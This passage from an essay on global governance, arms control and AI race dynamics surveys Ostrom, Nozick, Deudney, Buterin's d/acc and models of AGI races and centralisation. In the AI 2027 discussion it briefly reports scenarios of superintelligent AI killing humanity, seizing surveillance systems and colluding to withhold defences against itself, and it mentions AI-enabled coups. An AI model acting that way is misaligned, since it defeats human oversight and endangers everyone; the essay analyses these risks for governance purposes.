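In *Governing large-scale social-ecological systems*, Fleischman, Ban and colleagues (2014) examined five large cases and found that Ostrom's conditions helped to explain some but not others. The table gives their findings for ozone and applies the same conditions to a treaty limiting the weapons of great powers.

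| Ostrom's condition | Ozone agreement | Great powers' weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Clear limits on who and what the rules cover | Present | Clear for missiles, much less so for software |
| Rules that suit the problem and share costs fairly | Present | Difficult, because each side fears losing more than its rival |
| Participation in changing the rules | Present | Present, since no great power has to sign |
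| Monitoring | Present, by international agencies | Partial, and governments can withdraw it |
| Penalties that rise with the offence | Absent in practice | Weak, because the offender can retaliate |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Negotiation did this instead | No court that they must obey |
| Freedom to organise themselves | Early involvement of major producers did this instead | Present, since nobody stands above them |
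| Several layers of organisation | Present, with no clear effect | Possible through alliances |

The ozone agreement allows members to restrict trade with violators, but Fleischman and colleagues note that members had never done so. Few countries had much reason to cheat once companies could sell a good substitute for the ozone-depleting chemicals. Arms treaties differ most in this respect, because a state that gives up its missiles has no harmless substitute that deters an attack equally well.

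Rivals can monitor each other, but the monitoring can stop when they most need it. Under New START, American and Russian inspectors could each visit the other country's bases up to 18 times a year. The visits stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

Atlantic bluefin tuna fishing shows how an agreement can fail even when no member risks invasion. An international commission sets catch limits, but governments have bargained for their own fishing fleets, disputed the science and enforced the limits badly. Between 1985 and 2007, the western stock was stable but low, while the eastern stock declined. Scientists also didn't know the exact boundary between the two stocks.

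Having a ruler didn't save Indonesia's forests. President Suharto controlled them from the 1960s until 1998 and handed out logging concessions to keep the support of officers and other elites. Forest cover has fallen from about 85% of the country to less than half. Deforestation slowed after he lost power but later sped up again. Of the five cases Fleischman and colleagues studied, the three with close environmental monitoring (ozone, the Rhine and the Great Barrier Reef) had the best results, though with so few cases this is more a hypothesis than a tested finding.

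### Who should do the punishing?

Economists can vary one rule at a time in a *public-goods game*. In a typical version, four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among them. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 32 tokens. But if one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, that player ends up with 44 and the others with 24 each.

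Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter reported in 2000 that groups of the same four people contributed about 38% of their tokens on average over ten rounds. When players could pay to reduce each other's earnings, they contributed about 85%. But this punishment costs both sides money. In a later version of the experiment, each unit a player spent on it took three from the target. Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton found in 2008 that the gains from punishment clearly exceeded its costs over 50 rounds, whereas in ten-round games the costs had tended to be larger.

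A central punisher can be cheaper than letting everyone punish. In 2009 Rick O'Gorman, Joseph Henrich and Mark Van Vugt compared groups in which everyone could punish with groups in which only one member could. Members contributed equally to the common pot in both, but the groups with a single punisher earned more. Players may also create such an authority themselves. In 2012 Arne Traulsen, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski let people choose between punishing others directly and paying in advance into a fund that punished for them, much as taxpayers support a police force. Most chose the fund, provided that it also punished people who contributed to the pot but refused to pay for the fund. But they had to pay for it even when nobody cheated.

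Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman ran a similar game with 1,543 farmers in Uganda. They reported in 2011 that players cooperated more when they had elected the monitor who could punish them than when the monitor was chosen at random.

The most worrying result for great powers comes from a 2008 experiment in which Nikos Nikiforakis let players punish whoever had punished them. Players retaliated against about a quarter of punishments, cooperators became less willing to punish, and cooperation broke down. The groups earned less than they would have without any punishment. A country considering sanctions against a nuclear power also risks retaliation, with far more at stake.

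These games can't show how much states would contribute to a common effort, because the players are roughly equal, the stakes are small, and nobody can destroy anybody else. The experimenter also acts as a ruler, collecting every fine and stopping anyone from taking the pool by force. So the results favour a central punisher partly because the games leave out the danger that it will keep the money or refuse to step down. The games are better evidence about particular mechanisms, such as the damage retaliation does, than about whether the world needs a government.

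### Could technology replace the referee?

Better technology might ease both of Fearon's problems. Assadi considers *zero-knowledge proofs*, cryptographic methods for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The United States might one day prove that enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack without giving away where they are. AI assistants could help leaders compare complicated offers and foresee the consequences of refusing them. In 1914, for example, some leaders may have expected a short, limited war.

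Reliable lie detectors could reveal how determined a state is to fight, which satellites can't show. In the example where A didn't know whether B would lose 10 or 40 by going to war, if B was ready to fight, it could prove it, and A would demand 60 instead of 90. If B refused the test, A would conclude that B would lose 40 and demand 90. B would accept either demand, so there would be no war. But because A makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand, A would get the whole benefit, and B would do no better than before. States with weak bargaining positions may therefore resist transparency.

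Inspectors also have to trust their equipment. In 2015 a programming competition, the Underhanded C Contest, asked entrants to sabotage software for inspecting nuclear warheads. The software was supposed to output only yes or no, so that inspectors could confirm a warhead was real without learning its design. The winning program looked harmless but could accept an object with very little nuclear material in it. A country could use such a program to get credit for dismantling fake warheads while keeping its real ones.

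For commitments, Assadi describes a proposal that treaty members deposit large sums in advance and lose them if they cheat. In the example of shifting power, A could deposit 50 and lose the deposit if it ever took B's 45. This works only if whoever holds the deposit can still refuse to return it once A is much stronger. Bostrom and Carl Shulman have suggested "treaty bots", robots that rivals would build together to enforce an agreement automatically. The bots might not need a human referee, but each side would have to be sure that the other hadn't hidden anything in the code.

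Assadi doubts that advanced AI systems will easily make binding agreements by showing each other their code, as some futurists expect. If these systems resemble today's neural networks, their inner workings may be about as obscure to them as our brains are to us. He also thinks it is too early to be confident that technology will help honesty more than deception.

Binding commitments are also risky because a state can use them to make threats as well as promises. In the original example, A could build a machine that starts a war unless A gets 59. B would then do best to accept 41, since fighting is worth only 40. But if B builds the same machine at the same time, the two demands total 118 and can't both be met, so the machines start a war that neither side wanted, whereas an ordinary leader could back down at the last minute.

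An agreement that avoids all these problems might in effect be a government. Assadi says it isn't clear whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation, between 1781 and 1789, and a similar union of the whole world would be just as hard to classify. A treaty system that could overrule its members on every major matter would be a singleton, even without a president or capital, while a treaty that only banned one kind of weapon would fall well short of that. But to stop competition from eroding what people value, the members might also have to limit how fast each of them could grow, and a system able to enforce that would almost be a singleton.

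## Can any arrangement guard against both dangers?

Several thinkers have tried to design something between loose agreements and a world government. Four questions help to compare their designs:

- Does the arrangement stop catastrophic acts, such as a nuclear war or the release of an engineered disease?
- Does it restrain competition that leaves everyone worse off or erodes what people value?
- Does it keep any authority, including one it creates, from entrenching itself?
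- Does it leave people able to correct mistakes, including mistakes in the design?

Einstein's world government would probably stop wars and could restrain competition. But it would hold nearly all the major weapons and no country could leave, so people would have little protection if it abused its power. Today, by contrast, nobody can rule everyone, and countries can learn from each other's failures, but nine of them have nuclear weapons and no authority can make them disarm.

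### Many communities under a minimal state

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick defended a minimal state, which protects people from force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does nothing else. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick*, he also argued that such a state could be a framework for many communities. He doubted that one kind of society could be best for people as different as Moses, Picasso and Elizabeth Taylor. Under his framework, anyone may found a community or leave one. A commune can make its members share all their income, and a religious town can ban books, because the members accepted those strict rules and can go elsewhere.

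Competition for members is supposed to keep the communities decent, but it protects members less when leaving is hard. Suppose a carpenter's work is worth 10 a year to any community, and the carpenter would lose nothing by moving. If the carpenter's own community gives back only 4, another can offer 5, a third 6, and so on until the carpenter gets nearly 10. But if leaving means losing a home and friendships worth 3 a year, the community can keep 3 for itself and the carpenter will still stay. A community that makes leaving harder, for instance by keeping its members' property, can take more from them.

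Nozick knew that real communities would come into conflict and that some would hide the alternatives from their members, so somebody has to protect the freedom to leave. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas thinks a minimal state is the wrong body to do this. According to *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, he objects that its taxes might keep communities that produce little surplus from surviving, and that it would have to decide how to secure the right of exit. Kukathas prefers anarchy, but that leaves nobody to stop one community from conquering another.

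In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), Alexander imagines what the guardian would have to do. A wizard reveals a huge chain of uninhabited islands, and groups of like-minded people sail off to found communities for conservative Christians, extreme capitalists, feminists or dieters. A common government called UniGov stops them from fighting. *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* attributes UniGov's strength to its one narrow job of making every community respect the right to leave.

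Alexander gives UniGov much more to do. It commands a joint army, stops pollution that harms other communities, and prevents anyone from broadcasting to communities that don't want to listen. It also regulates how parents raise their children and taxes people who use a community's expensive schools and then move away to avoid paying for them. Each power addresses a real problem but also requires UniGov to use its judgement, for example about how much pollution is too much.

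A woman who wants to leave Alexander's "Christiantopia" can go to the nearest UniGov embassy and get a free flight out. If anyone threatens her or her family, UniGov "burns their city and salts their field". Alexander is exaggerating, but even a milder punishment, such as a blockade, would hurt the people it was meant to protect, including others who wanted to leave.

Children may not know that leaving is possible. *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children* points out that parents in an isolated community could leave them ignorant of other ways of life and unable to cope outside. Alexander proposes a compulsory class, taught by a UniGov representative, in which every child learns about the other communities and how to reach an embassy. This would help, but it would also give one government access to every child in the world, which a would-be tyrant would value almost as much as the army.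 Without such a class, it is hard to tell whether people who stay have freely chosen to. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Most young Amish later choose to join the church, perhaps because they like the life or because they aren't prepared for any other.

UniGov's army would deter an invasion, but Alexander describes no system for finding hidden weapons, such as a lethal virus grown in a closed community. UniGov could add inspectors to the teachers and embassies it already has everywhere, but then even the communities that most wanted to be left alone would have to live under surveillance.

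Nozick's framework also does little to prevent value erosion. He held that a state may not force one community to subsidise another, which rules out even the 0.1% transfer in the earlier example. Alexander would let UniGov tax rich communities to help poorer ones.

Both schemes appeal mainly because people can correct mistakes by leaving. A guide to Nozick from Essential Scholars (2023) notes that members can abandon a community that turns out not to benefit them. Alexander doubts that many would. Canada is next to the United States, is equally developed and has policies that many Americans say they prefer, but hardly any of them move there, because their jobs, friends and families are at home. Online communities are much easier to leave, but Grimmelmann (2025), in *Cyber-Libertarian Exit*, says that all of them tend to develop a moderation bureaucracy once they pass a moderate size. People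 also can't leave UniGov, however easily they can move between communities.

### Deudney's mutual restraint

Daniel Deudney, who wants several authorities to agree before anyone can use nuclear weapons, developed what he calls republican security theory in *Bounding Power* (2007). He argues that anarchy and hierarchy are dangerous for the same reason, because somebody can use violence without restraint, whether a neighbour under anarchy or the ruler under hierarchy. A republic tries to avoid both dangers by binding its members and officials with rules that each of them can help enforce. He calls this kind of order "negarchy".

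How much anarchy people can tolerate depends on how badly and how quickly they can hurt each other. Two tribes with a mountain range between them can manage without common rules. Deudney thinks the whole world has become too dangerous for anarchy because nuclear missiles can cross an ocean in about half an hour. But a world state with all the missiles could be a despotism. He thinks nuclear weapons already create a kind of despotism within a country when one leader can decide to use them.

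Deudney's alternative is a union whose members give up some powers together, keep others, and require several independent approvals for the most dangerous decisions. It differs from a world government, which has one supreme body, and from a balance of power, in which each state stays free to arm and change sides and restrains the others only by being able to fight them. If three bodies each had a 1% chance per year of wrongly approving a nuclear attack, and their errors were independent, the chance that all three would do so in the same year would be one in a million. If all three relied on the same faulty radar, the chance could be close to 1%.

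Deudney's main historical example is the United States between 1787 and 1861. The Constitution let the president command the army but gave Congress the power to declare war. It also barred Congress from funding the army for more than two years at a time. The states kept militias and appointed their officers. In *The Federalist* No. 46, James Madison calculated that the federal government could support an army of at most 25,000 to 30,000 men, which would face nearly half a million militiamen if it tried to oppress the states.

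The union avoided both a military dictatorship and a major war between its members for over seventy years, but it also protected slavery. The Constitution required free states to hand back people who had escaped from slavery, so the common authority denied them Alexander's right to leave. When southern states seceded, the federal army had only about 16,000 men. Abraham Lincoln asked the states for 75,000 militiamen, and four more states seceded instead of sending theirs. The war killed more than 600,000 people and left the federal government much stronger.

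A worldwide union on this model could restrain the governments that joined it. It would do less to stop a terrorist group with an engineered virus, because mutual restraint works on parties that have something to lose. It also couldn't tax fast-growing members to protect the slower ones unless most of them agreed.

### Dividing power over AI

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, apply separated powers and federalism to AI. They argue that some advanced AI systems, whether or not they are conscious, have become centres of power in their own right, alongside people, the state and enterprises. AI systems already screen job applicants, decide on loans and choose what information people see, often with little human involvement. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues trace five kinds of power among the four groups: economic, epistemic (power over what people know), narrative,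 authoritative and physical. They want institutions at several levels in which each group can check the others.

This helps people notice, for instance, that neither the government nor the public could easily resist a company that supplies both the government's software and the public's news. But the scheme relies on the institutions of liberal democracies with market economies, and its designers leave authoritarian states for separate study. It therefore defends against concentrated power within a country but offers little protection against an arms race between the United States and China.

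Creating a check also means giving somebody power. OpenAI's board was supposed to be able to overrule the company's commercial interests for the sake of safety. In November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without properly explaining why, and reinstated him within days after employees threatened to leave. According to Fortune (2023), Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, said the episode made the structure look like an abject failure because five unaccountable people had made key decisions on secret information. The board was also too weak to uphold its decision.

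Governments may not want to share control either. Leicht, in *The New AI Policy Frontier*, says governments mostly let a technology become decentralised when they recognise its importance too late, and they already recognise AI's. He suggests keeping economic uses separate from military ones, so that decentralising the economic uses doesn't seem to weaken the country. He suspects this will be difficult, because the features that make an AI system commercially valuable probably make it strategically valuable too.

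### Making defence easier than attack

Another approach tries to reduce the need for a guardian. *Differential technological development* means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Buterin calls his version d/acc, short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration (*d/acc*, 2025). He wants people to build technologies that make defence easier without giving more power to a central authority.

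These two aims support each other. He argues that when attack is easy, people live in constant danger until the strongest party takes over, often by offering protection. Small and free societies can survive when defence is easy. His favourite example is Switzerland, where mountains made invasion difficult while trade remained easy.

Buterin's examples fall into four areas. For physical defence, they include better fortifications and Starlink, a satellite network that can keep people online when cables fail (Wiblin and Harris, 2024, *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*). Against disease, he favours air filters, early detection through wastewater testing, and vaccines that any modern medical facility could make from published instructions. In computing, he wants software that engineers can mathematically prove is secure. Against misinformation, he praises Community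 Notes, which adds a correction to a social media post when users who usually disagree with each other find the correction helpful.

He describes how this might work in 2042. A new virus appears, and within a day people's pocket air testers can detect it. People are advised to wear a mask when the tester beeps and to stay home if they are infected. About 60% do so, and the outbreak ends within two months. The arithmetic is plausible. If each infected person would normally infect four others, clean air halves that, and 60% of people avoid passing the disease on, then each case leads to 0.8 new cases and the disease dies out without anyone forcing the other 40% to cooperate.

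Markets won't necessarily pay for such defences. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen 2024) argues that markets supply safety well when customers can see the danger and suffer from it themselves. The Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, lost its buyers after several crashes, and rival manufacturers learned to build safer planes. But markets do badly when the harm is slow, hard to see or spread over everyone. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to CFCs, which solved the visible problem but damaged the ozone layer.

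Nielsen (2023) pointed out in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that Buterin didn't say how markets should change. Buterin has since put more emphasis on ways to fund public goods without central planning. One is quadratic funding, which adds up the square roots of people's donations to a project and squares the total. If 100 people give $1 each, the project is entitled to $10,000, while a single donation of $100 entitles it to only $100. Organisers scale the amounts down to the money they have. This rewards broad support, but Buterin concedes that it can become a popularity contest. In his newer scheme, deep funding, jurors compare pairs of projects, and competing AI models extend their judgements to thousands of others. Someone must still provide the money, and without taxes everyone can leave that to somebody else.

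Decentralised groups also seem better at rewarding good projects than at stopping bad ones. When Buterin proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's quadratic funding, many participants hated the idea. He observes that even very democratic organisations often leave punishment to a central board.

Buterin's first d/acc essay, in 2023, had no definite plan for slowing down dangerous work. Critics in AI safety objected that superintelligence might arrive within a few years, before the defences were ready, and he found this the most convincing argument against him. So in 2025 he added two measures. The first is legal liability for people who use, supply or develop AI that causes harm, and perhaps for the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks and uses in an attack. Making owners liable would give every hospital, laboratory and power company a strong reason to improve its security. But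 he admits that liability wouldn't cover militaries, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

Buterin would support the other measure, a "soft pause", only if liability seemed too weak. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received three signatures each week from major international bodies, at least one of them not connected to any military. Withholding a signature could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Buterin calls both measures stopgaps, because he thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. By May 2026 he was speaking of "sanctuary technology", which *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) describes as systems that provide safety and coordination without removing people's freedom.

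Making every community easy to defend may leave people less protected from their own leaders, though, because tyrants can use the same defences. North Korea's nuclear weapons, for example, protect its regime from outsiders. Easy defence helps free people most if individuals and small groups can afford it, and helps dictators most if only states can. UniGov would also find it harder to rescue anyone from a community that could defend itself perfectly.

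### Attacks with no affordable defence

Nielsen thinks defensive technology may not always be enough. He expects scientists eventually to discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions for mass destruction like those in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario. Whether a recipe is ruinous often depends on existing defences. A virus is harmless to an immune population, and a missile shield is worth more if it is built before the missiles. But some recipes may defeat any defence, and then the only protection is to avoid the research that leads to them. Nielsen's extreme example is an easy way to make a large black hole on Earth, which he finds implausible. He worries more about self-replicating machines that consume the environment.

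Nielsen offers no evidence that such a recipe exists, and says that people's opinions on this depend heavily on their training. Physicists and chemists have seen how much power can lie hidden in matter, while many economists find the danger unconvincing. But if even one such recipe exists, d/acc can't replace policing. Nielsen still wants to speed up both safety and useful technology, including forms of safety that companies have no commercial reason to provide.

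Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, makes a related objection. In one version of the scenario, superintelligent AI kills humanity. Buterin replied in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that if one side gets technology that powerful, its opponents will too. He thinks society should "armor the sheep" instead of hunting every wolf, because a powerful AI could take over surveillance and police systems. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo agrees that defences are preferable where they work, but notes that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because nobody could make everyone impossible to kill. Another participant in the discussion points out that the most capable AI systems in the scenario are working together, so they could decline to produce any defence that would stop them.

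Both objections seem right about particular threats, but they don't make defence pointless. Clean air and better vaccines would still help against most diseases. If defences dealt with nine threats out of ten, the police would need to watch far fewer laboratories and materials.

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds work on secure AI, argues that people have neglected multipolar futures because they assume one central AI project would be safer. It notes that such a project would be a single point of failure, and wants to apply the logic of seL4, a small program at the core of some secure computer systems. Under seL4, each component can reach only the parts of the system it needs for its task, so a hacker who takes over one component can't automatically control the rest. Engineers have proved mathematically that this isolation works. The institute also hopes that personal AI assistants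 could find and negotiate agreements among very large numbers of people, which might solve some coordination problems without a central broker.

Political power is harder to isolate than software. An inspector can bribe a general, and an army can enter a building without a program's permission. Foresight presents its ideas as starting points for further work, and they don't yet include a way to stop a group that refuses to use secure systems.

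### Who restrains the enforcer?

None of these proposals does well on all four questions.

| Proposal | Stops catastrophic acts? | Restrains harmful competition? | Prevents entrenchment? | Allows correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's framework, worldwide | Open attacks, but few hidden ones | Only force and fraud | Weakly | People can leave a community but not the state |
| Archipelago | The same, unless UniGov adds inspectors | Yes, through taxes and pollution limits | Weakly, since UniGov has the main army and teaches every child | People can leave a community but not UniGov |
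| Deudney's union | Mostly those by member governments | Where members agree | Well, if members stay strong enough to resist | Yes, but members can block reforms |
| d/acc | Those with an affordable defence | Very little | Well, if ordinary people have the defences | Yes, because no one controls every experiment |

The recurring difficulty is that an authority strong enough to enforce a few rules may also be strong enough to break them itself. Madison's calculation suggests a partial solution. An enforcer usually has to defeat only a few offenders at a time, while a tyrant has to defeat almost everyone, so an authority could be strong enough to enforce the rules but too weak to become a tyrant.

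Suppose there are 100 communities, each with a military strength of 1, and a common authority with a strength of 20. The authority can defeat any group of up to 19 communities, but all 100 together could easily defeat it. If it tried to seize power, it would need 40 communities on its side to match its opponents, since 20 plus 40 equals the strength of the remaining 60. An authority with a strength of 60 would need only 20 allies, and one that had disarmed every community would need none.

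This works only if the communities recognise an abuse and resist it together. A clear, narrow mandate helps, because people can more easily agree that an army shouldn't close newspapers than that it has set a tax too high. The members also need to be of roughly similar size. If one had a strength of 40 and sixty others had 1 each, the authority couldn't restrain the strongest member unless more than 20 of the others joined in. Real countries are uneven in this way, with the United States alone accounting for more than a third of the world's military spending. And if a technological breakthrough let the authority disable everyone else's weapons, their combined strength would no longer matter.

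A hidden laboratory is harder to find than to seize, and these two jobs can be given to different bodies. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, reports violations to the UN Security Council, which can authorise force. An inspectorate without soldiers is much less dangerous than a police force that has both inspectors and soldiers. However, any of the Security Council's five permanent members can protect an offender with its veto.

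Buterin's soft pause limits an authority by allowing it to stop only all the chips at once. Three bodies would each have to sign every week to keep the chips running, and they couldn't switch off a rival's computers while leaving a friend's on. But any one of them could threaten to stop every chip unless its demands were met. If each had a 5% chance per year of withholding its signature for a bad reason, there would be about a 14% chance per year that at least one would. Requiring only two of the three signatures would cut the yearly chance of an unjustified shutdown to under 1%, but then a body that noticed a real danger couldn't stop the chips by itself.

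A machine that enforced fixed rules might come closest to an enforcer that can't exceed its powers. Bostrom's barely noticeable superintelligence is an example, if its makers could be sure that it would keep to the rules. They would also have to decide who, if anyone, could change the rules. Any mistake would be permanent if nobody could, and a small group with that power would rule the world. Letting three-quarters of the communities change the rules would avoid both extremes, although a tyrant who controlled that many communities could still change them.

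All of these checks take time, and an outbreak or a missile launch may leave only hours or minutes. An enforcer could have emergency powers that expire unless others renew them. The Roman Republic did something similar by appointing dictators for at most six months, and for about three centuries they gave the power back. Then Sulla took the office without a time limit in 82 BC, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. Each had an army more loyal to him than to the Republic.

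## Should advanced AI be controlled by a few or spread among many?

A developer that fears losing to a rival may skip safety tests it would otherwise run. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this risk, in which teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some skill and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus *s*. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability equal to that team's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

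A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 1 − *e* if a rival does, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. Teams therefore don't mind who wins when *e* is 0, but consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. Each team's skill is drawn at random from between 0 and *μ*. When *μ* is large, differences in skill mostly decide the race, and a team gains little by cutting corners.

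Suppose two bitter enemies (*e* = 1) compete, *μ* is 1, and neither knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. Both begin with complete safety and an even chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a percentage point, its chance of winning rises by a point. The cut costs it only half a point, because it bears the extra risk only when it wins. So the cut pays, and the rival makes one too. As their AI gets less safe, winning becomes less valuable, and they stop cutting at *s* = 0.5. With *n* teams, the general result is

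*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

up to a maximum of 1. The table shows the chance of disaster for several cases with *μ* = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

These percentages aren't forecasts, since they depend on the value chosen for *μ*. If *μ* were 3, two bitter enemies who knew nothing about anyone's skill would take every precaution. But the direction of each effect is informative. Less enmity always makes the race safer, and having fewer teams usually does too. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because only unskilled teams then cut corners, and a larger field is more likely to include a skilled one. With *μ* at 10 and an enmity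 of 1, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

A more surprising result is that the danger rises when every team knows every team's skill, because the leader then takes only as much care as its lead allows. A team that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter enemy chooses a safety level of 0.3, and evenly matched teams take almost no precautions.

In that model the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the weaker side a chance that depends on how decisive the race is. A state that is half a point ahead might win 62% of the time in one race and over 99% in a more decisive one. The paper finds that it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own, unless the race is very decisive. States that discover they are far apart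 compete less, and this usually outweighs the danger of discovering that they are close. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

### When is it selfish to slow down?

In both models, a disaster is no worse than victory by the most hated rival, which understates the case for restraint if the disaster could kill everyone. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) let the harm from a catastrophe, *C*, be larger than the value of winning, which they set at 1. Two states choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe.

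In a simplified version of their game, if both states pause, each has an even chance of building a safe superintelligence later and the loser gets nothing, so the pause is worth 0.5 to each. A state that breaks the pause is sure to win, but its expected gain is only 0.85 − 0.15*C*. This is less than 0.5 if *C* is above about 2.3, so a state that thinks catastrophe would be at least that bad will keep to the pause. But if its rival races anyway, pausing lets the rival win without reducing the risk, so the state will race too. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, and which one happens depends on whether the states trust each other.

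Roussel and colleagues call this the "Trust" world. In their model, if catastrophe seems less damaging, either both states race whatever the other does, or a cautious leader pauses while the laggard tries to overtake. If it seems damaging enough, both pause without needing to trust each other. The researchers think governments are moving towards restraint, and cite a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is proven safe. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. But public worry is weak evidence of what governments will do, as the nuclear arms race showed.

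Companies might also restrain themselves. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies expressed support. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. In the model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits forever.

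Suppose that racing makes both firms' profits grow by 20% a year, while keeping pace with safety would make them grow by 10%. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, both firms are better off keeping pace with safety once that risk exceeds 10% a year. The firms race when the risk is low and slow down when it is high. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. In this example the firms would accept a 9% chance of catastrophe every year, which is unsettling, because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would slow down more readily if they cared about everyone else's losses.

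Hidden progress makes restraint harder to maintain, because a firm can build a large lead before its rival notices and responds. So Fudenberg and Koh favour transparency about what firms have developed internally, while Armstrong and colleagues found that such knowledge increases the danger. The findings differ because teams in Armstrong's older model choose once and can't react to each other. Transparency looks more useful in a long race where firms can see and respond to each other's moves. But racing encourages secrecy, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out, and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

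There is a little evidence about how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices increased a player's risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. People were no more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. Looking through the data afterwards, the researchers found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development when they had fallen behind, and especially after their opponent had chosen it.

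That finding came from 338 people but was exploratory, so it needs a new test. In the game, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gave the same game to leading language models and found that they played more extreme strategies than people. This is a reason to be cautious about letting AI advisers decide how fast to race.

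### One project or several?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds that merging Western AGI projects to end the race between them would have surprisingly uncertain benefits. American companies would stop racing each other, but they would still face competition from China.

Merging American AI companies into one project might give the United States a longer lead and therefore more time for safety. Suppose the United States would otherwise reach AGI in 24 months and China in 30. If combining the companies' computers saves four months, the American lead grows from six months to ten, and the project could use the extra time for testing. But China might respond by merging its own companies. If that saved China six months, the American lead would shrink to four. The American project might also lose time to bureaucracy, or to a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, where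 most advanced chips are made. And a government that had merged its companies to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause just before reaching AGI.

A leader could instead offer the laggard a deal. *The IAEA Solution* models one in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This works only if the laggard values what it gets more than its chance of winning. The International Atomic Energy Agency offers a similar bargain on civilian nuclear power.

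Merging has mixed effects on security too. One project would have fewer systems to protect and could call on the government's best defences. But it would also be a much more tempting target, and foreign governments might attack it earlier and harder. Forethought thinks the merged project's models would probably be harder to steal, but can't say whether this would outweigh attackers' stronger motive to try.

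Centralising AI development would more clearly concentrate power. Competing companies have the expertise to notice if a rival is hiding something, and a reason to expose it. They also have to sell their best systems to the public to make money. A single project could keep its best systems to itself, and someone planning an AI-enabled coup would have fewer outsiders to fool. The government could require the project to sell access and submit to checks, but it could also drop those requirements later. Forethought's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that centralising would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. This assumes that regulation can keep competing companies reasonably safe, and the case for competition is weaker if governments can't provide that.

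*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that any centralized AGI project run by the US government continually assess whether it is on track to solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. A project without American rivals could more easily act on bad news, but its managers could also more easily hide it.

Bringing in allies might reduce the concentration of power. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, ranks a private project, a national project and an American-led alliance with companies on seven qualities. The alliance comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding an adversarial race, and resistance to misuse. The national project comes first only on security, and the private one only on feasibility. Belfield models the alliance on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies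 shared the costs and the technology. That programme became notorious for delays and overspending.

The rankings are Belfield's judgements, and two of them seem doubtful. Beijing might find an alliance that holds most of the world's advanced chips more threatening than an American project. The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan for much the same reason, even though the plan offered it membership. Belfield considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable.

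Belfield also describes three institutions that don't require a single project. National regulators would license the largest training runs, an international agency would inspect those regulators, and countries that refused inspection couldn't import advanced chips. This system could restrain several developers at once, but only while chips remain hard to make, as they are now. Many steps in chip production involve only one to three companies, while each item on the international list of controlled nuclear goods is made by six to 59.

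### Who would hold the votes?

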